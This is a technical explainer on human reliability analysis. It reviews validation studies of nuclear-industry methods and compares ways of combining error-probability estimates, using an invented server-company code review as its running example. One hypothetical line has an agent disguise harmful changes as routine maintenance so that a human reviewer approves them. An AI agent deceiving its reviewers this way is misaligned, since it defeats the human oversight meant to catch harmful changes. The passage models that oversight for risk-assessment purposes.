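In the 1990s Barry Kirwan compared predictions with recorded error rates. He gave thirty experienced analysts two days to assess thirty tasks from the CORE-DATA database. All but one of the tasks had error rates observed in plants or simulators. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used Justification of Human Error Data Information (JHEDI), another method common in the British nuclear industry.

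On average, 72% of Kirwan's estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and the other 28% fell outside even this wide range. If the true HEP for the code review were 0.02, the range would run from 0.002, which is well within the company's limit, to 0.2, which is far above it.

Guessing would probably have done worse. If the true HEPs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.00001 and 1, an analyst who gave the midpoint of that scale for every task would be within a factor of ten for 40% of them. If Kirwan's tasks covered a narrower range, the same approach would score higher and 72% would be less impressive.

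The methods differed somewhat, with JHEDI giving the most conservative (pessimistic) results, followed by HEART and then THERP. The analysts also differed from one another. Those using HEART disagreed about which generic task to choose, while those using THERP and JHEDI disagreed about how to model and divide the task. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with the recorded rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a paper that applies HEART to medication errors, reports that scores on the factor-of-ten test ranged from 60% to 87%.

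Kirwan's analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. According to the 2008 review by Boring and colleagues, the overlap between perceived and actual accuracy was only 23%, and overconfidence and underconfidence were equally common. A company with three estimates would therefore have little reason to favour the one from the most confident analyst.

The main limitation for the code review is the choice of tasks. Kirwan left out actions that require reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, which is much of what the engineer does. Even among the tasks he kept, the THERP analysts had trouble with those involving diagnosis.

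Two other studies tested methods outside nuclear power. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory and decide when to stop a machine for maintenance. They failed with a probability of 0.029. SLIM predicted 0.037, and THERP predicted 0.016 or 0.024 depending on the multiplier. These predictions are good, but they are for the average over twelve versions of the task. When judges ranked the twelve by difficulty, their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the real one. They expected a second, time-critical task to matter most, but payment for good performance and the frequency of maintenance mattered more. An HEP can therefore be about right on average even when the analyst is wrong about which conditions are dangerous, although the judges were not HRA specialists, which may explain part of the poor ranking.

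Maguire compared HEART estimates for aviation tasks, such as landing, with US Army records and found that they agreed within a factor of ten. He first had to adjust the records for unreported errors, so the comparison depends partly on that adjustment.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study was the first major study to compare HRA predictions directly with the performance of operating crews in simulated accidents of the kind that risk assessments cover. Fourteen licensed crews, all from one plant, worked through four scenarios in a full-scale research simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts submitted fourteen analyses covering fifteen human failure events. To avoid bias, staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

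The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes two scenarios that show how conditions affect crew performance. In both, a steam generator tube breaks, and the crew has to identify and isolate the damaged generator, with failure defined the same way. All fourteen crews succeeded in the basic version. In the complex version, some of the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews did not meet the criterion.

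The predicted HEPs for the same event varied significantly between methods, although the organisers had defined the events strictly and described the scenarios in detail. Some analyses gave values that were too low for the hardest events. Some of these analysts had left out diagnosis, while others had correctly described the problems the crews would face but had not raised the HEP to match. The HEPs often did not rank the events correctly by difficulty, and some analysts gave events of very different difficulty HEPs that were less than a factor of ten apart.

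These underestimates are more surprising given what researchers expected. During the pilot, Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues considered scenarios so hard that 20% to 50% of crews would fail. They wrote in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking* that such scenarios might not be very interesting to test, because the consensus was that most methods would give HEPs of that size.

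The errors went in both directions. In another scenario, the steam generators lost their water supply, and some crews did not start emergency cooling before the generators dried out, but all of those crews started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's rules for dependence, and their HEPs were too high because the rules gave too little weight to the new information the crews received after the first failure. An engineer who reads the same code twice gets no new information, so the crews' better-than-predicted performance may not carry over to the code review.

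No method gave consistently high or low HEPs. The NRC therefore doubts that analysts can rely on methods such as SPAR-H to produce a cautious upper value. But only SPAR-H had two teams, so the organisers could not tell how much of the variation came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

### The same method in different hands

The US HRA Empirical Study addressed this problem by having at least two teams of analysts apply each of four methods. Nine teams took part, and four crews from an American plant ran the scenarios in its training simulator. Unlike the analysts in the Halden study, the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

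*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that, for most events, teams using the same method produced HEPs within about a factor of ten of each other. One larger gap arose because a team misunderstood the event's definition. The SPAR-H teams agreed less closely than the teams using the other three methods. One of those three was ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), in which analysts build a narrative of how a crew could fail.

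In the invented example, the server company's estimates of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 also differ by a factor of ten from one to the next. Because only one analyst used each method, the company could not tell whether the methods or the analysts had caused the difference. It would need a second analyst to repeat at least one of the calculations.

Teams sometimes reached similar HEPs for different reasons. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found that teams with matching totals had attributed very different shares of the risk to diagnosis and to carrying out the action. At the server company, two analysts might both estimate 0.02, one because the engineer could misunderstand the code and the other because the engineer could press the wrong button. The matching numbers would hide this disagreement, which matters because better training in reading code would help only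 with the first error.

Most teams ranked the events in roughly the right order, although some reversed the two hardest. All four crews failed the hardest event, and many teams had underestimated its HEP. Liao and colleagues attribute the underestimates to shallow analysis of how the scenario would unfold, or to wrong assumptions drawn from the interviews with plant staff. All the teams correctly identified the easiest event, but their HEPs for it varied widely, and a couple were far below the rest. Analysts do not seem to agree on how often people fail when conditions are good. This is a problem for the code review because its ordinary conditions are supposed to be the simple case.

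The teams disagreed less overall than those in the Halden study. They may have learned from that study, since some analysts took part in both and most knew its results. The plant visits and the teams' familiarity with American crews may also have helped. The organisers could not separate these explanations.

### What a few crews can establish

With so few observations, the HEP may be below 1 even when all four are failures, or above 0 even when none of three are. The table therefore gives exact 95% confidence intervals for six events, calculated from the published counts.

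| Event | Crews that failed | 95% interval for the HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Halden, broken tube, basic version | 0 of 14 | 0 to 0.23 |
| Halden, broken tube, complex version | 7 of 14 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| US, hardest event | 4 of 4 | 0.40 to 1 |
| US, second hardest | 3 of 4 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| US, third hardest | 0 of 4 | 0 to 0.60 |
| US, easiest event | 0 of 3 | 0 to 0.71 |

The easy events provide very little evidence about which prediction is best. If the HEP for the basic tube break were 0.02, fourteen crews would all succeed about 75% of the time, and if it were 0.0002, they would almost always all succeed. The observed result therefore fits both predictions, although they differ by a factor of a hundred. Telling them apart would take far more runs. With an HEP of 0.01, 300 runs in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so it takes about 300 failure-free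 runs to be 95% confident that the HEP is below 0.01, and no plant has that many crews available.

The hard events are more informative. If the HEP for the hardest American event were 0.1, and crews failed independently, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. Four crews are therefore enough to reject a prediction of 0.1, but too few to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9.

The studies could therefore detect a prediction that was much too low for a difficult task, but they could not detect a tenfold error in either direction in a prediction of 0.01 for an easy task. Most HEPs in a nuclear risk assessment are for tasks that people nearly always do correctly, so the simulator results provide the least evidence about the range that analysts use most. The organisers of both studies knew this and judged the methods mainly on how well the analysts had explained the crews' difficulties.

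### The effect on a plant's calculated risk

A disagreement about HEPs matters to a safety case only if it changes the calculated risk. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, measured the effect on risk using the model of the Gösgen-Däniken nuclear plant in Switzerland. For 25 operator actions, they calculated the diagnosis part of each HEP with HCR/ORE, a successor to HCR that uses data from simulator experiments, instead of THERP. They left the execution part unchanged.

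HCR/ORE treats diagnosis as a race against the clock. It assumes that crews' response times follow a lognormal distribution, so the probability that a crew has not responded in time is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(T / T_{1/2})}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the time available, $T_{1/2}$ is the median response time, $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithm of the response times, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With twenty minutes available, a median of five minutes and a $\sigma$ of 0.7 (invented values), the probability is about 0.02. If the analyst instead estimates a median of ten minutes, the probability is about 0.16.

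The change of method lowered twelve of the 25 HEPs, raised eleven, and left two unchanged at the precision Kancev and Hausherr give. The largest fall was by a factor of about four, from 0.014 to 0.0034. The largest rise was by a factor of about twelve, from 0.0045 to 0.053. This rise was for an action with a median response time of an hour, which the analysts had lengthened to 111 minutes to allow for stress and a mediocre interface.

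The plant's calculated core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core, fell by about 33% even though nearly half of the HEPs had risen, presumably because the actions whose HEPs fell contribute more to the risk. A reactor has many safeguards, so a large change in one HEP may hardly affect the total. The server company's model includes only one person, and without the automated test the accident rate is proportional to the HEP. Increasing that HEP from 0.0045 to 0.053 would raise the rate from 0.18 to 2.1 harmful live changes a year, above the system's limit of one.

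Kancev and Hausherr describe their analysis as relatively rough, and they did not compare either set of HEPs with observed failures. The lower core damage frequency is therefore not evidence that HCR/ORE is more accurate. HCR/ORE also rests on the assumption that a crew will reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time, which fits code review poorly.

### Whether the errors cancel

Combining several estimates is most useful when their errors scatter around the truth, because high and low values then partly cancel. No method at Halden was consistently high or low, which is some evidence that errors do scatter this way. But a combined value is for one event, and for the hardest events many of the errors were in the same direction. Suppose the true HEP is 0.5 and four teams estimate 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is about 0.07, and no average of them can be higher than 0.2.

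Part of this pattern would appear even without a general bias towards optimism. A probability close to 1 can hardly be overestimated, and the organisers identified the hardest events partly by watching crews fail. Analysts who keep their HEPs within a narrow range will also tend to give values that are too low for hard tasks and too high for easy ones, and there were too few crews to check the estimates for easy tasks. So the evidence supports expecting underestimates for a task that is much harder than it looks, such as spotting a subtle flaw in plausible code, but it doesn't show that HRA underestimates human error in general.

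Analysts may also make the same mistakes because their estimates share sources. The American teams interviewed staff at the same plant, so one trainer's mistaken view could have affected several HEPs. Some methods also use numbers from others, as SLIM at Ispra and SPAR-H both did with THERP. Three estimates with common sources provide less information than three independent ones, so their agreement should not make an analyst much more confident.

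The evidence doesn't justify giving any method extra weight across all tasks. THERP gave the most consistent results between teams at Ispra, but consistent results can still be inaccurate. At Halden, no method outperformed the others over the whole set of events. Methods based on performance shaping factors tended to do better on carrying out actions, and narrative methods on assessing a situation and deciding what to do. Code review is mostly assessment and decision, so ATHEANA, a narrative method, might well give the server company the best account of how its engineer could go wrong. But richer accounts did not reliably lead to more accurate HEPs at Halden, so there is little reason to give ATHEANA's number more weight than the others. To justify unequal weights, the company would need to use each method to predict the miss rate for a set of known harmful changes, and then count how many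 its engineers approved.

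## Selecting one method, dividing the task, or taking the worst value

The server company could average its four HEPs for the code review, but analysts in the nuclear industry often reach a single value in other ways. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability*, asked eleven analysts how they choose a method, and none mentioned averaging. Some used one method throughout. Several calculated two values and used the higher, or used one method for the thinking part of a task and another for carrying it out.

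### Choosing one method

An estimate from a single method is easy to follow. An assessor can check one set of ratings against one set of instructions, and the company does not have to explain how it combined a THERP value with a SPAR-H value when the two refer to different units of work.

The right choice depends on what the company wants to find out as well as on the task. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) compares the methods most common in American nuclear regulation with the agency's list of good practices. NRC concluded that each method can work in many applications if analysts respect its limits, and it did not approve or reject any of them. For example, it advised analysts who have to find out why people might fail not to rely solely on a method that treats lack of time as the cause of every error.

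Suppose the server company is deciding whether to show the engineer whole files instead of only the changed lines. HCR/ORE, which calculates the chance that a person runs out of time, would give the same HEP for both displays unless the engineer also worked at a different speed. If the company is instead deciding whether to cut the review from twenty minutes to ten, HCR/ORE is the natural choice, because THERP's 0.1 for a routine check would not change.

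A method can suit the question being asked and still lack the scrutiny a regulator wants. When a nuclear plant raises its power output, operators may have 20 minutes for an action instead of 25, and plant owners have used HCR/ORE to recalculate the human error probability. In an NRC meeting transcript, one speaker was bothered that, as far as the speaker knew, the agency's staff had never reviewed that model.

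Practical constraints also affect the choice of method. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA*, Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006) recommended four methods for new spacecraft: THERP, CREAM, SPAR-H and Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), which combines generic tasks with multipliers as HEART does. They considered only methods that NASA could use immediately and that American analysts already practised, partly because export rules restricted the design information to US citizens. They acknowledged that this excluded some very good methods, and warned that the methods come from the nuclear industry, so their data and time scales may not suit space missions.

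According to Boring and colleagues, NASA's analysts may use the four methods alone or together. But an analyst who applies two methods to the same event still has two estimates, unless each method covers a different part of the event.

In 2006, the commissioners who head NRC asked their Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to propose either a single model for the agency or guidance on which models to use in which circumstances (Vietti-Cook, 2006, *Staff Requirements*). The committee was to work with the staff and outside stakeholders.

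After reviewing the existing methods, the staff eventually decided instead to build a new one that combined their strengths. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) for Nuclear Power Plant Internal* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes the result, which NRC developed with the power industry and which covers control-room crews responding to disturbances while a reactor is producing power. The staff planned further versions for other applications, on a shared psychological basis, and the commissioners themselves later asked for methods specific to each application. One of these is IDHEAS-ECA, which NRC developed because analysts were applying HRA to situations that the existing methods did not cover. The request for one model therefore led to several, which suggests that the staff did not think one set of numbers could serve every task.

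Kohlhepp's analysts disagreed about whether to choose one method for a whole plant or choose separately for each action. Six preferred one method and four preferred more than one. One of the six doubted that any HEP was accurate and thought that a consistent ranking of the actions by difficulty was about the best that HRA could offer. Mixing methods would spoil the ranking. This is a good reason to use one method if a company wants to know which task to improve, but not if it has to meet a numerical limit.

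Selection is also easy to abuse. "Change of methodology to achieve a more favorable answer is like cheating," one of Kohlhepp's respondents wrote. Choosing the lowest estimate can greatly understate the HEP even if every calculation is sound. If four methods have independent, unbiased errors with an error factor of 10, the lowest of the four estimates will be less than a quarter of the true HEP about half of the time.

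The problem can also arise, less obviously, in honest work. Another respondent normally used THERP's tables but sometimes changed the value for a well-practised action when the result looked wrong. For example, an action might dominate the plant's calculated risk even though its HEP was only 1 in 10,000 and the operators had 24 hours to perform it. The change may well have been right. But an analyst who rechecks only the values that make a plant look dangerous will correct overestimates and leave underestimates alone, so the calculated risk will tend to fall.

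In *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016), the analysts chose paths through the method's decision trees without seeing the probabilities at the ends, and the researchers calculated the HEPs afterwards. The server company could use a similar safeguard by asking one person to rate the engineer's conditions and another to look up the numbers, although an experienced SPAR-H analyst would probably know the multipliers by heart.

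### Adding the thinking to the doing

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, has a software package called the HRA Calculator that divides each human failure event in two. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, describes the calculation. A crew can fail to initiate the correct response, with probability $p_c$, or initiate it and then fail to carry it out, with probability $p_e$. THERP supplies $p_e$. HCR/ORE or the Cause-Based Decision Tree Method (CBDTM) supplies $p_c$, which covers noticing, diagnosing and deciding. The HEP for the whole event is

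$$\text{HEP} = p_c + (1 - p_c)\,p_e \approx p_c + p_e$$

The approximation holds when both probabilities are small. Dividing the task is attractive because analysts can use each method for the part it suits best. For example, THERP's tables are a more natural source for the probability of operating the wrong switch than for the probability of misunderstanding a situation.

Suppose the server company's engineer has to recognise a harmful change, then find it in a long queue and block it. Out of 1,000 harmful changes, the engineer misjudges 20. The engineer judges the other 980 correctly but blocks the wrong item in about five cases. In total, about 25 harmful changes go live, so the HEP is about 0.025. Adding the two kinds of error is right here because no change is counted twice.

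Adding estimates only makes sense when they cover different ways of failing. Suppose a second analyst estimates the misjudgements alone, using another method, and also gets 20 in 1,000. Adding the two estimates would count the same 20 changes twice and give 40 in 1,000, which neither analyst believes. If the second analyst had got 100 in 1,000, the sum of 120 would again be higher than either estimate.

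In practice the two parts can easily overlap. CBDTM has a decision tree for skipping a step in a procedure, and THERP has a table for omitting one, so an analyst who uses both may count the same slip twice. One of Kohlhepp's respondents avoided this by counting the slip only under CBDTM. In the IDHEAS test, one team counted the effect of missing information under two failure modes, which raised its HEP above those of the other teams.

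Dividing the task can also leave some errors uncounted. Dawson points out that the HCR/ORE data exclude crews who misdiagnosed the situation. If an analyst adds an HCR/ORE value to a THERP value for execution, the total omits the chance that an engineer quickly reaches the wrong conclusion, which is probably the most important failure for the code review.

An analyst who divides the task could rate the same engineer as highly stressed while deciding and moderately stressed while pressing the button a few seconds later. In the HRA Calculator, analysts could rate stress as low, moderate or high for the execution part, but only as low or high for HCR/ORE. Kohlhepp's respondents were evenly split on whether the two ratings should match. Listing every way the review can fail before choosing any method would expose most gaps and overlaps, but it wouldn't remove this inconsistency.

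### Keeping the higher value

Several of Kohlhepp's respondents calculated $p_c$ or the whole HEP with both HCR/ORE and CBDTM and kept the higher result. CBDTM has eight decision trees, each for one failure mechanism. Four concern information that is unavailable, unnoticed, misread or misleading. The other four concern a crew skipping part of a procedure, misinterpreting it, applying it with faulty logic or deliberately violating it. The analyst follows each tree to a probability, multiplies it by the chance that nobody corrects the error, and adds the results.

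Suppose the server company's agent describes its harmful changes as routine maintenance. An analyst might treat this as misleading information. If the written instructions contain no warning about such mismatches, the tree gives 0.01 for an engineer with specific training in spotting them, 0.1 for one with only general training, and 1 for one with neither. The analyst takes 0.01, gives no credit for recovery and treats the other seven mechanisms as negligible. For HCR/ORE, the analyst assumes a median response time of five minutes and a $\sigma$ of 0.7, as in the earlier example.

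| Time available | HCR/ORE | CBDTM | Higher value | Failure by either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 20 minutes | 0.024 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 24 hours | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last HCR/ORE value is absurdly low. It comes from extending a lognormal curve far beyond the times at which anyone has observed crews. As Dawson explains, the real probability should level off, because some crews will misunderstand the situation however long they have. CBDTM sets a lower limit on the estimate.

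Analysts have understood EPRI's guidance on this differently. One of Kohlhepp's respondents wrote that EPRI's report on the two methods, TR-100259, "clearly says" to use CBDTM as the lower bound, and so took the larger value. Another took the larger value because the industry had no guidance or consensus. Dawson restricts HCR/ORE to the range that the data cover and recommends CBDTM outside it. He calls it generally good practice to run both and use the highest reasonable HEP.

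These accounts support using CBDTM as a check on HCR/ORE, which has a known defect when people have plenty of time. NRC also suggests supplementing HCR/ORE with a method such as CBDTM or ATHEANA, because HCR/ORE has no systematic way to identify the causes of a wrong diagnosis. It notes that CBDTM was not intended for actions with little time, so neither method is a safe substitute for the other. None of this establishes a general rule that the highest value from any set of methods is correct, so it gives the server company no reason to adopt HEART's 0.16 just because it is the largest of its four HEPs.

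EPRI's 2025 method for dependence, which EPRI (2026) summarises, covers several actions that could all fail for a shared reason. If their cognitive HEPs are similar, the analyst assigns the lowest one to the shared failure. This makes sense mathematically, since the chance that all the actions fail can't exceed the chance that the least likely one fails.

Taking the higher of these two values can also understate the risk. HCR/ORE estimates the chance of responding too slowly, and CBDTM mainly estimates the chance of misunderstanding. If these are different ways of failing, the analyst should add the two values. At twenty minutes, the higher value gives the server company 0.95 harmful live changes a year, just within its limit of one, while counting both routes gives 1.3. Taking the higher value, which analysts do for caution, would therefore pass a system that ought to fail. With only two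 values the error is limited, because the higher one is always at least half of the sum.

Keeping the higher value can also hide the effect of a change. If the engineer had only general training, CBDTM would give 0.1. Cutting the available time from 25 to 20 minutes would then raise the HCR/ORE value from 0.011 to 0.024, but the higher of the two values would stay at 0.1.

The same thing can happen across a whole risk model. Suppose a hardware fault causes one outage a year and the engineer's errors cause 0.8, so replacing the hardware is the better investment. If the analyst replaces the engineer's HEP of 0.02 with a cautious 0.1, the errors appear to cause four outages a year, and the company may spend its money on reviewers instead. One of Kohlhepp's respondents similarly warned that very high minimum HEPs could mask important hardware vulnerabilities. Most respondents wanted some minimum,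 usually between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, although Kohlhepp found little justification for that range.

Cautious estimates compound when an accident requires several people to fail. Suppose an accident happens only if the engineer approves a harmful change, an operator misses the alarm and a manager fails to restore the service. If the best estimate for each failure is 0.02 and the failures are independent, the combined probability is 0.000008. Using a cautious estimate of 0.1 for each makes each individual probability five times higher, but raises the combined probability to 0.001, which is 125 times higher.

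Chandler and colleagues limit this damage by using very high HEPs only for screening. The analyst puts them into the risk model to see which human errors could matter, then analyses those errors in detail. An error that hardly affects the result even at a very high HEP needs no further work. This saves effort, and the final risk estimate relies on the cautious values only where they make little difference.

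The highest value can also be too low. If two methods have independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, both will be too low a quarter of the time. Shared errors make this more likely, and at Halden many of the estimates for the hardest events were too low. Adding methods can raise the maximum but can't lower it, so a company that stops after two has an advantage over a more thorough competitor. A company can also discard a high value as unreasonable, which again lets it choose estimates by their results unless it defines "unreasonable" in advance.

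### Asking a panel of experts

Experts can also settle on probabilities before anyone analyses a particular event. The IDHEAS method for reactors at power has 15 crew failure modes, such as dismissing critical data or misinterpreting a procedure. Each has a decision tree whose branches describe the crew's conditions. A structured panel of experts estimated the HEPs for the paths through these trees. Xing and colleagues treat the panel's judgements as distributions instead of single values.

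A panel can consider combinations of conditions for which nobody has counted failures. It can also draw on psychology, simulator results and operating experience at once, whereas the way factors combine in a formula must be fixed in advance. Because the panel members do not know which plants will later use a path, they can do little to favour a particular safety case.

Experts will still disagree, and ATHEANA deals with this through a consensus-based process in which they estimate the HEP for a specific scenario. Its guidance gives them a common scale, on which a failure is "likely" at about 0.5, "infrequent" at 0.1, "unlikely" at 0.01 and "extremely unlikely" at 0.001. The experts imagine how many crews out of ten or a hundred would fail, and may choose values between these points.

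If the server company ran such a panel, two engineers might say 0.1 and a third 0.01. Discussion could reveal that the third assumed the reviewer would run the code on a test server. The engineers would then have been estimating two different tasks, and the panel should agree on the definition before anyone gives another number. If the experts still disagree after that, the spread is real epistemic uncertainty. Pressing them to agree could hide it, particularly if the others defer to the most senior person. The panel can instead combine the separate estimates mathematically or report a wide distribution.

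Analysts who use a panel's values can still disagree. In the IDHEAS test, four teams of analysts and the project's own team applied the method to five events. Liao and colleagues found that for one event two teams chose the same failure modes and paths, so their HEPs were identical. For another, all five teams agreed on the main way a crew would fail, but they chose adjacent paths in its tree, and two of the HEPs were about a tenth of the other three.

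The teams had also guessed an HEP for each event before the researchers calculated the results. For the event that everyone considered easiest, the guesses were within a factor of ten, but the calculated HEPs differed by a factor of about a hundred, so the trees increased the disagreement in that case. The results were preliminary, and the method did broadly reproduce the difficulty of the two events with simulator data. But the panel had fixed only the numbers at the ends of the branches, and each team still had to decide which branch described the crew.

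The server company couldn't use those numbers as they are, because the method assumes trained control-room crews with established roles and procedures. It would have to convene its own panel, whose members would have no record of missed harmful changes to check their estimates against.

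## Averaging the estimates and combining them by Bayes' theorem

Pooling means combining several probability estimates of the same event by a mathematical rule. It lets the server company use all four values for the code review without having to justify choosing one. The company instead has to justify the rule, the weights, and the assumption that the four values can sensibly be combined.

### Three kinds of average

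For $n$ estimates $h_1$ to $h_n$ with equal weights, the two familiar averages are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_i h_i\right)^{1/n}$$

A third rule averages log-odds. The odds of failure are $h/(1-h)$, so an HEP of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. The analyst averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability:

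$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{h_i}{1-h_i} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled HEP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The table applies all three rules to the code review and to variations on it. With 40 harmful proposals a year, of which at most one may go live, the company needs an HEP of 0.025 or less.

| Estimates | Arithmetic | Geometric | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four values: 0.1, 0.16, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
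| HEART at 0.03 instead of 0.16 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| SPAR-H at 0.0002 instead of 0.02 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| The alternative choice in every method | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The invented values 0.002, 0.02, 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

For the original four values, the averaging rule affects the result less than one of the analyst's earlier choices does. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the result by about a fifth, while calling the review a "miscellaneous" task in HEART lowers the geometric mean by about a third. If the analyst makes the alternative choice in every method, all three averages meet the limit, though the arithmetic mean only just does. The average therefore still depends on the judgement that went into the separate values.

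The choice of rule matters more when the estimates are far apart. For the three invented values, the arithmetic mean gives 3 harmful live changes a year and the geometric mean gives 0.8, so the system passes only under the geometric mean.

A single extreme value can also decide the outcome. The SPAR-H value of 0.0002, for an engineer with a spare day, hardly changes the arithmetic mean but brings the geometric mean below the company's limit. An estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other methods gave. High outliers affect the arithmetic mean more. If HEART gave 0.54, the arithmetic mean would double to 0.18, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.093. The log-odds rule treats 0.99 and 0.01 as equally extreme, so it pools them to 0.5, while their geometric mean is about 0.1.

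HRA analysts have traditionally used the geometric mean. In a technique called absolute probability judgement, experts estimate HEPs directly, and analysts take the geometric mean unless the group reaches a consensus. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, tried the technique with pilots, controllers and ground staff for a new landing-guidance system. The group could not agree, so the organisers used geometric means. For one error, in which a crew captures false information about the approach path, the estimates ranged from 0.00002 to 0.0011, with a geometric mean of 0.00021. Some ranges were too wide for anyone to accept the mean with confidence, yet estimates from the exercise have been used in safety cases.

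### What each rule preserves

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the early theory of such rules. Theorists call the arithmetic mean linear pooling. Geometric or logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean and then rescales the results so that the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1, a step HRA analysts usually leave out. The geometric mean of the four failure probabilities is 0.069 and that of the four success probabilities is 0.911. Dividing 0.069 by their sum, 0.980, gives 0.070, which matches the log-odds result because logarithmic pooling and averaging log-odds are equivalent for an event with two outcomes.

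Analysts often choose a pooling rule by which relationships between probabilities it preserves. Linear pooling preserves sums. Suppose one analyst thinks the engineer fails by misunderstanding the code with probability 0.01 and by pressing the wrong button with probability 0.09, and another analyst reverses the two figures. Both give 0.1 for the whole event. Linear pooling of the parts gives 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.1. Geometric pooling gives about 0.03 for each part, or only 0.06 in total. Teams in the US simulator study reached similar totals from very different parts, so an analyst who uses a geometric mean should probably pool the totals rather than the parts.

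Logarithmic pooling has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity, which means that the result is the same whether the analysts update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two analysts put the probability that a review failed at 0.02 and 0.2. Both then learn that the engineer approved the change in under a minute, which is ten times as common in failed reviews as in successful ones. Their probabilities rise to 0.17 and 0.71, and linear pooling gives the arithmetic mean, 0.44. If the company had pooled first and updated afterwards, linear pooling would have given 0.55. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.42 in either order.

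According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula has both properties, though simply adopting one expert's view is an exception. The same paper reports an objection by the statistician Dennis Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave as one. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) also rejects external Bayesianity as a requirement when people start from different prior beliefs, and proposes a weaker version that linear pooling satisfies. Rejecting the requirement seems right for the two analysts. A very fast approval is some evidence that the pessimistic analyst was right, so that analyst deserves more weight afterwards, which fixed weights don't allow.

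Pooling can also disturb a third relationship, independence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes this among the arguments against linear pooling. Suppose one analyst gives a failure probability of 0.02 for both the engineer and the automated test, another gives 0.2 for both, and each thinks the two safeguards fail independently. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.0004 for the first analyst and 0.04 for the second, with an arithmetic mean of about 0.020. But multiplying the two pooled values gives $0.11 \times 0.11$, or about 0.012. Logarithmic pooling preserves independence in this simple case, but Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report that it cannot do so in general, and they doubt that a rule should preserve every such relationship. The higher figure, 0.020, is arguably better in this example because, if the company doesn't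 know which analyst is right, a failure by the engineer makes the pessimistic view of the test more likely to be right too.

The choice also depends on how much a difference between small probabilities matters. A scoring rule grades forecasters on the probability they gave to what happened. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that linear pooling corresponds to the quadratic scoring rule and logarithmic pooling to the logarithmic one. If a failure occurs, a forecaster who gave it 0.001 instead of 0.01 scores 0.036 points lower under the quadratic rule, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 2.3 points lower under the logarithmic rule, which has no lower limit. Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice as a value judgement about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are nearly the same. For one engineer and 40 harmful proposals a year, the difference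 between them is 0.36 harmful changes a year. In an accident model that multiplies several HEPs, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold.

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be fair to the experts but has no good justification as a way of finding the truth. In their view, geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently. For people with separate information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and adjusting for the starting probability they shared. Suppose two analysts both start with an error probability of 0.1 for a particular review. One then learns that the engineer is tired, the other learns that the display is broken, and each moves to 0.2. Someone who knew both facts should go higher than 0.2. The multiplicative rule gives 0.36, while any average of the two estimates gives 0.2.

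The four methods are much closer to the case of shared information, because the same analyst applied them all to the same description of the engineer. Combining their estimates by multiplication would therefore be a serious mistake. The simplest version, which assumes even prior odds, would turn the four values into an HEP of about 0.00003.

### Pooling points and pooling distributions

So far each method has contributed one number. If each contributes a distribution, the analyst can average either the distributions or their percentiles, and the results can differ greatly.

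Suppose one method gives a median of 0.002 and another gives 0.2, each with an error factor of 3. Taking the geometric mean of the medians, of the 5th percentiles and of the 95th percentiles gives a median of 0.02 and a 90% range of 0.007 to 0.06. That range excludes both original medians, and its error factor is still 3, so it doesn't reflect the hundredfold disagreement between the methods. Averaging the distributions instead gives a distribution with two peaks and a 90% range from about 0.0009 to 0.47, which better represents what the company knows.

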